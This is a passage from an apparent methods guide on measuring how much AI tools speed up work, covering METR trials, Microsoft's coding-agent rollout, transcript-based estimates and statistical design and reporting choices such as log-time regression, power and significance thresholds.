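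Another way to make participation less unpleasant is to forbid AI on one task in five instead of one in two. The smaller control group makes the estimate less precise, so the researcher would need about 156 tasks to match the precision of 100 evenly divided ones, if times vary equally in both conditions. The extra tasks may be worthwhile if they keep the most enthusiastic AI users in the study. The researcher could also randomise pay. If better-paid developers submitted more tasks and showed a larger time saving from AI, that would suggest that selection was distorting the results at the lower pay rate.

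Giving everyone the same set tasks prevents withholding completely, but people can still refuse to join or give up halfway if they have to work without AI. Comparing two AI systems removes that problem too, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did both. Participants had to make a program for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. Each was randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time.

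People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4). Unlike time per task, this measure compares times for the same result, so nobody can look fast by doing worse work. It also leaves out the hours when only the AI is working, so it suits people who use agents.

The pilot used a single task whose result is easy to express as a number, unlike the results of many professional tasks. The 1.8 also doesn't include the gain from using Opus 4.6 instead of no AI. A researcher could in principle multiply the gains from a series of such comparisons, each between one model and its successor. But the series would have to start with a comparison against unaided work, and errors would build up with each multiplication.

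### Staggered access

A company about to introduce a tool can give it to people in random order, as in the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, so nobody has to give anything up. This is probably the best design for a new tool in an occupation where few people use AI yet, but programmers may use another AI product while they wait.

Colleagues can also influence each other's use of AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager already used it. This may be because similar engineers work in the same part of the company. But if the tool does spread between colleagues, some people on a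 waiting list will find a way to use it early. It's safer to stagger access by department than by person.

A staggered rollout can measure the effect only until the last group gets access. With a waiting period of two months, it cannot show whether people get better at using the tool over a year or whether the additional code causes maintenance problems later.

### Pull requests at Microsoft

Researchers can also use existing records, which does not require anyone to work without AI for a study. Microsoft's engineers chose whether to use the agents, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues had to estimate what the users would have done without them.

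The researchers counted the pull requests merged (added to the shared code) by engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026. They compared these engineers with others who never used either agent. Using 15 months of earlier data, they fitted a statistical model of how the users' daily output moved with that of the non-users. They then used the model to predict what the users' output would have been until the end of April if they had not adopted the agents. This method, called synthetic control, accounts for holidays and other events that affect both groups.

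Users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The estimate was 29% for February and 20% for March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Copilot's code completion and chat had long been available to most engineers, so these figures describe the effect of adding agents to existing AI tools.

To check the method, the researchers pretended that the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025. The estimated effect should then have been close to zero, and it was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. The users were therefore probably not already pulling ahead in the autumn. The check does not rule out that engineers tried an agent in January because they were starting projects that involved a lot of coding.

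A further analysis compared each user's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. This is weaker evidence for an effect of the agents, because an engineer who is on holiday or in meetings for half the week has fewer chances to use an agent and also merges less code. The researchers treat the pattern as an association, partly because weeks of heavy use may contain easier tasks.

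The estimated gain from the same method was larger for Copilot CLI (25%) than for Claude Code (11%). But different engineers used the two products, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They disclose this and say it may have influenced their choices.

Splitting changes into smaller ones could produce a gain of this size on its own. If engineers split 12 of every 100 pull requests into three each, the total rises to 88 + 36 = 124, a 24% increase. There is no evidence that this happened, but the study cannot rule it out, and it did not measure the value of the pull requests. In a survey, one engineer mentioned splitting a huge test project into five files, a change they would never have attempted before. This may well be useful, but it is also task substitution, and it counts the same as fixing a serious fault.

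The study is good evidence that engineers who adopted agents submitted more finished changes. To find out whether they also produced more value, the company could ask managers to rate a random sample of changes without knowing which engineers used an agent. It could also track how many changes later needed repair.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a METR note of July 2026, the researcher Thomas Kwa asked how much more research this represents. The note uses a standard formula from economics:

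research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the other work did not change, an eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The result depends heavily on β, which is a guess. A β of 30% gives 1.9, and a β of 70% gives 4.3. The result depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. It stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 when Kwa varied this assumption over a wide range. This stability is partly luck, because the calculation is least sensitive to the assumption when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

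All of this assumes that each line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by that central estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, Kwa's estimate of the gain in research output then falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

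People may also write code that works but has little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete repeat of a project's statistical analysis for one quick check. Suppose that of every eight lines Anthropic now writes, three are as valuable as the old code and five are worth a tenth as much. The eight lines are then worth 3 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.5 of the old ones, and research output rises by a factor of √3.5, or about 1.9.

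Kwa still thinks the gain is probably more than twofold, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits their research, but Kwa acknowledges that they may also write more code because it has become more fun. A reader who commented on the note on the forum LessWrong described a different limit. The reader's team could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

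Progress also speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because AI research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a rule of thumb by Ryan Greenblatt that estimates the gain in progress by raising the gain in output to the power of 0.55. By this rule, researchers who produce 2.83 times as much would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.77.

### Time estimates by a language model

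When people will not work without AI, a language model can estimate how long their work would have taken without it. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR instructed GPT-5 to leave out failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

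METR estimated the time people actually spent by dividing each day into ten-minute periods and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A period counted once even if the person was using several agents. Dividing the model's estimate by this time gives the time-saving factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

Both the estimated time without AI and the measured time with it can be wrong. Suppose someone types messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31, and the model estimates that the work would have taken 80 minutes without AI. The messages fall into two ten-minute periods, so the factor is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. But if the person spent the time from 9:10 to 9:30 reading the agent's code, the work took 40 minutes and the factor should be 2. The method can also overstate the time spent, because a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

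METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for eight more from the finished code and the task descriptions. The model's estimates correlated at 0.83 with the human ones on a logarithmic scale, but were typically off by a factor of two to three. An error that large could make a true factor of 4 look like 2 or 8. The human estimates were also guesses, since nobody had done the work without AI.

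In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was higher than the human one. Several staff members also estimated their own savings at the end of the day, and all of their figures were lower than those from the transcripts. This is partly because people tend to work on what they know well, so they would have needed less time than the general engineer assumed in the model's estimates.

Task substitution inflates the factor further. One person examined eight pull requests and would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time. If such work were worth nothing, a factor of 4 would mean only 2.1 times as much useful work (4 × 0.53). The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding, but no faster in four hours of meetings, gets 2.5 times as much done in the day.

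For these reasons, METR treats each factor as a soft upper limit on the person's gain. The person with the highest factor had on average at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Running agents in parallel may explain that person's high factor, but with only seven people in the sample, the cause could also be a different job or a habit of asking agents for less important work.

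The same weakness affects estimates for whole economies. METR discusses Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for the tasks in the transcripts by 80%. But a category such as translating documents covers many different jobs, and people are most likely to ask Claude to do the ones it does quickly, so applying the 80% to the whole category exaggerates the gain.

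Transcripts are cheap to collect and cover ordinary work, so they are useful for following one team over time or finding the tasks on which AI seems to help most. Before using transcripts to measure the size of the gain, researchers should test the method on tasks from a randomised trial, where people have done comparable work without AI.

### The pace of research as a measure

For some organisations, researchers can measure the final product instead of hours or lines of code. An AI company's product is a model, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, were improving with how fast they had improved before.

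METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

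This measure avoids most of the problems with the others, because nobody can withhold a task and code that contributes nothing doesn't count. But it compares the company with its own past, and other things have changed since then, including its staff and computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not account for the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

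The result also depends on the choice of data. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely adapted to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

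METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. Few researchers will get such access. Readers also cannot check all of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

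## Estimating the effect and its uncertainty

Becker and colleagues reported that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Calculating such figures from working times requires a statistical model, and the choice of model can change the result.

### Why researchers take logarithms

Working times have a long upper tail because they can't fall below zero, but a difficult term or a phone call can stretch the time for one sentence to many minutes. In the Czech translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, editors averaged 6.0 seconds per word when translating from scratch and 8.0 with one system's drafts, but the largest value was 1,482 seconds. One such value among 1,000 raises the average by about 1.5 seconds, which is most of the 2.0-second difference between those two conditions.

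Delays also tend to grow in proportion to the time a text takes. A slow translator may take 50% longer on every text, which adds 5 minutes to a 10-minute text and an hour to a two-hour one. It therefore makes sense to express the effect of AI as a percentage, but averages of percentages can contradict each other. In this invented example, two 600-word texts each take an hour without AI. With AI, one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours.

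| | Without AI | With AI | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 600 and 600 | 1,200 and 300 | +25% |
| Minutes | 60 and 60 | 30 and 120 | +25% |
| Logarithm of minutes | 4.09 and 4.09 | 3.40 and 4.79 | 0 |

AI appears to make the translator 25% faster in the first row and 25% slower in the second. Average words per hour is misleading because it gives more weight to the quick text, although the slow text takes up most of the working day. On a logarithmic scale, halving and doubling are equal steps in opposite directions, so they cancel out. Using logarithms also reduces the influence of very long times.

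The third row describes the typical proportional change, but the total still rose from two hours to two and a half.

### A regression for working time

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. For working time, it can take this form:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + person + task + error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The starting level, from which the other terms add or subtract |
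| β × AI | The effect of AI, where AI is 1 if the person may use it and 0 if not |
| δ × log(forecast) | The expected length of the task, as forecast before assignment |
| person | How much slower or faster this person is than average |
| task | How much longer or shorter this task takes than its forecast suggests |
| error | Everything else, such as an interruption or a lucky idea |

A mixed-effects model treats the people and tasks as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each varies within its group. It can separate differences between tasks from the error only if several people do the same task, as in most translation experiments.

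To convert β into a percentage, the researcher calculates e^β − 1, where e is about 2.718. Becker and colleagues used a version without the person and task terms. Each task had only one developer, and differences between developers explained little once the forecasts were in the model.

The published interval, 1.02 to 1.39, is enough to recover the estimate on the logarithmic scale. The logarithms of its ends are 0.020 and 0.329, and their midpoint is 0.175, which matches the reported slowdown because e^0.175 = 1.19. Each end lies 0.155 from the midpoint. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is 0.155 ÷ 1.96 = 0.079.

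The estimate is thus 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.027. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 27 of 1,000 such trials.

The developers' forecasts served as a measure of task difficulty, so adjusting for them made the estimate more precise. The forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times and so accounted for roughly 36% of the variation (0.6²). If that also holds on the logarithmic scale, the adjustment improved precision as much as having 56% more tasks would have (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not influence the forecasts. Adjusting for a forecast made afterwards could hide part of the effect of AI.

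Tasks in the AI condition had forecasts about 9% longer, which explains much of the gap between the 19% slowdown and the 34% slowdown from simple averages. Adjusting for the longer forecasts (1.34 / 1.09) leaves a slowdown of about 22%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the logarithm, which gives very long tasks less weight.

A regression on the logarithm of time can show no effect even when AI increases average time, because the percentage calculated from β applies to the average only if AI leaves the proportional spread of times unchanged. A coding agent, for example, might finish some tasks in minutes and waste an afternoon on others. If it left the typical time unchanged but raised the standard deviation of the logarithms from 0.8 to 1.0, β would be zero while average time rose by about 20%. Researchers should therefore report total hours alongside the regression.

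### Models for edit counts

Edit counts need a different model because many of them are zero, and zero has no logarithm. The simplest option, the Poisson model, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Edits usually vary much more, because an editor may accept one sentence and rewrite the next, and the Poisson model then makes results look too certain. The negative binomial model has an extra parameter, k, for this variation:

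variance = mean + mean² ÷ k

If editors make an average of four edits per segment, a Poisson model predicts that they will leave about 2% of segments unchanged, and a negative binomial model with k = 1 predicts 20%. If they actually leave 45% unchanged, a zero-inflated model may fit better. It estimates the share of segments that editors would never change and, separately, the number of edits in the rest.

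Sarti and colleagues used a zero-inflated negative binomial model for edit rates in their experiment with highlights. The translator's identity significantly affected the share of unedited segments, so the decision to leave a segment alone seems partly a personal habit. AI assistance can affect this decision, the amount of rewriting, or both, and a single average would not distinguish these effects.

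### Many segments do not replace many people

Tasks done by the same person tend to resemble each other, which would have reduced the effective sample size if METR had assigned AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight. Each developer did about 15 tasks. With a within-person correlation of 0.1, the design effect would have been 1 + (15.4 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.44, so the 246 tasks would have given as much information as about 101 independent ones.

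| People | Tasks in total | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 246 | 101 |
| 16 | 2,460 | 151 |
| 32 | 246 | 147 |

Doubling the number of people helps about as much as giving the same 16 people ten times as many tasks. The equivalent number could never exceed 160 (16 ÷ 0.1), however many tasks they did.

METR avoided most of this loss because each developer worked in both conditions, which largely cancels out lasting differences in speed. But AI may help some people more than others, and extra tasks from the same people do not remove that uncertainty. If everyone does half their tasks in each condition, the standard error is approximately:

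standard error = √(τ² ÷ people + 4σ² ÷ tasks)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the effect between people, σ is the standard deviation of the remaining variation between tasks, and "tasks" is the total number of tasks. If the second term alone gives METR's standard error of 0.079 and τ is 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.093. The interval then runs from 1% faster to 43% slower.

Becker and colleagues left this uncertainty out of their main interval because they had randomised tasks but had not drawn the developers at random. When they repeatedly resampled both developers and tasks, the interval was somewhat wider. The main interval is appropriate for the developers in the trial, but a claim about similar developers needs the wider one.

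The Migros Bank test had only four translators. Läubli and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model for each language and found a significant effect of machine drafts for French (the test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002) but not for Italian (p = 0.33). They warned that such small samples increase the risk of false positives.

The uncertainty is clearer if each of the four translators is treated as one observation. Their average change in log speed was 0.26, a 30% gain in speed, but the 95% interval runs from 19% slower to 108% faster. The interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way instead of 1.96 because four people give a poor estimate of how much translators differ. We can't tell from this test how much translators in general would gain, though it is evidence about these four.

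### Planning the sample by simulation

A researcher can use pilot data to check whether a planned study is large enough:

1. Fit the model to the pilot data to estimate how much people, tasks and effects vary.
2. Choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 15% less time (β = −0.163). The effect found in the pilot is a poor choice, because researchers are more likely to continue after a pilot that exaggerated it.
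3. Generate artificial data with that effect for the planned number of people and tasks, including the expected dropouts.
4. Analyse the artificial data exactly as planned for the real data.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often the result is significant. This share is the study's power.

The following table approximates the result with the formula above, using τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.6. Everyone works in both conditions.

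| Plan | Power if p must be below 0.05 | Power if p must be below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people, 15 tasks each | 42% | 15% |
| 16 people, 60 tasks each | 73% | 41% |
| 64 people, 15 tasks each | 94% | 76% |

The last two plans have the same total of 960 tasks, but the one with more people is much more likely to detect the saving. The formula slightly overstates this chance for 16 people, as a simulation would show. A pilot with five people gives only a rough estimate of τ, so it's worth running the simulation with both a low and a high value.

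### Differences in effect between people

A mixed-effects model can also estimate the effect of AI for each person. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fitted such a model to the data from METR's second trial. The average time saving was 7%, and the largest estimate for any developer was 25%. The model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, because someone with few tasks can look exceptional by luck.

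Estimates for individual people are very imprecise without this correction. With 15 tasks and the variation in METR's first trial, a developer whose speed AI did not change could easily appear to take anywhere from 46% less time to 86% more. Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown for 75% of the developers, but this is weak evidence about any particular developer.

TFD also estimated a 12% saving on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This fits METR's concern that developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. But TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, so a new study would need to confirm the pattern.

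To claim that two groups differ, a researcher must test the difference itself. In the second trial, METR (2026) estimated savings of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. The published intervals imply a difference of 0.16 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about the same size, so chance could easily explain it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that testing such a difference takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

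### Analysis plans fixed in advance

A researcher with three outlier rules, two measures of time and two sets of control variables can run 12 analyses and report only the most favourable. Preregistration makes this harder to hide. To preregister a study, the researcher deposits a dated plan in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, before collecting data. The plan should name the main outcome, the model, the sample size and the rules for excluding data.

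**Several outcomes.** If a study tests ten unrelated outcomes and AI affects none of them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To address this, the researcher can name one main outcome or divide the significance level by the number of outcomes. No correction is needed if a claim requires every test to succeed, such as the claim that AI saves time and keeps quality within an agreed limit.

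**Outliers.** Zouhar and colleagues counted at most ten seconds of thinking time per word and noted that the choice of filter significantly affected the result. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of long times but increases that of very short ones. If a segment typically takes 30 seconds, accidentally confirming it after half a second is as extreme on the logarithmic scale as spending 30 minutes on it. The plan therefore needs a rule for both very long and very short times.

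**Missing tasks.** In METR's first trial, developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. They dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. The slowdown was 42% among developers who finished all their tasks without AI and 21% among those who finished all their tasks with it. Both groups were slower with AI, as in the main result, but the size of the slowdown depends on which developers are included.

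Becker and colleagues also filled in missing post-review times for 27 tasks that had not gone through review, using the average for the same condition. This is simple, but it treats guesses as observations and so slightly understates the uncertainty. If someone abandons a task after, say, four hours, a survival model can use the fact that the task would have taken at least that long. The model still assumes that an unusually long remaining time was not the reason people gave up, so the researcher should also repeat the analysis with unfavourable values for the missing times.

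Researchers may change the plan if they disclose the change and report how it affected the result. METR used a different randomisation method for 25 early tasks, then abandoned it because the developers' task lists were too short. Excluding those tasks changed the slowdown from 19% to 20%.

### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* combines standards from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Three of its five principles are construct, internal and external validity. The fourth, statistical conclusion validity, is about whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. The fifth covers transparency, repeatability and verification, so that outsiders can check the work.

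The 33 guidelines apply these principles to designing, analysing and reporting a trial. One is to look for harms such as loss of skill. The framework also distinguishes four levels of openness: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and having others repeat the work. It cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate.

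According to the framework itself, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, and some teams will find the requirements demanding.

The most contentious guideline is to use a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, with possible exceptions for direct replications and preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed this threshold in *Redefine statistical significance*. Their evidence from replication projects is quoted in *Let's Set Half a Percent as the Standard for Statistical Significance*. In psychology, 50% of results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%.

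The stricter significance level requires about 70% more participants for the same 80% power. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) proposes instead that researchers choose a level for each study and explain their choice. *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?* reports that Lakens and colleagues also feared that requiring larger samples would lead to fewer replications and more studies of whoever is easiest to recruit. The stricter level would not be worth those effects in this field, where students and crowd workers are already common substitutes for professionals.

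The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. With separate groups, 80% power and a significance level of 0.005, this requires about 330 to 590 people in total. The 16 studies discussed in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a median of 110 participants, and many studies of professional translators have fewer than 30.

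METR's 19% slowdown would not meet the stricter level, since its p-value is about 0.027. The French result at Migros Bank would meet it, although it comes from two people. A strict level protects against chance variation only if the statistical model estimates that variation correctly, and it does not protect against withheld tasks or careless timing.

The 0.005 significance level is reasonable for a general claim that AI speeds up a profession, especially if the claim will influence policy, but it is too strict to require of every study of professionals. A company deciding whether to try a tool for three months can act on weaker evidence because it can reverse the decision. Most studies should report the estimate and its interval, describe p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive, and spend any extra money on recruiting more participants.

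*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. Such descriptions can explain a result, and they may be the most useful output of a study with four participants. But a buyer can't use them to determine whether a 10% saving was due to chance.

### What a report must disclose

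The guidelines recommend stating the main result in one sentence that includes its limits. For METR's first trial, that sentence could be "Among 16 experienced developers working on 246 of their own open-source tasks in early 2025, permission to use AI increased working time by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%) compared with working without generative AI."

The report should also disclose:

- how the researchers recruited the participants, what they paid them, and how much experience the participants had with the work and with AI
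- who chose the tasks, and whether people could withhold any
- the exact AI version and settings, and the tools available in the control condition
- whether chance assigned people, teams, texts or tasks, and by what method
- how often people in each condition actually used AI
- how the researchers measured time, which gaps they removed, and the results under other rules
- the required quality, who judged it, whether the judges knew the condition, and how far they agreed
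- the main outcome, the date and location of the analysis plan, and every departure from it
- the full model, including how it allows for repeated work by the same person
- the effect in minutes and as a percentage, with its interval and exact p-value
- the number of missing, abandoned and excluded tasks in each condition, with reasons
- which effects the study was too small to detect, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for small uplift studies
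- who funded the study, and any ties to the maker of the AI
- where others can find the data and code, or why the researchers withheld them.
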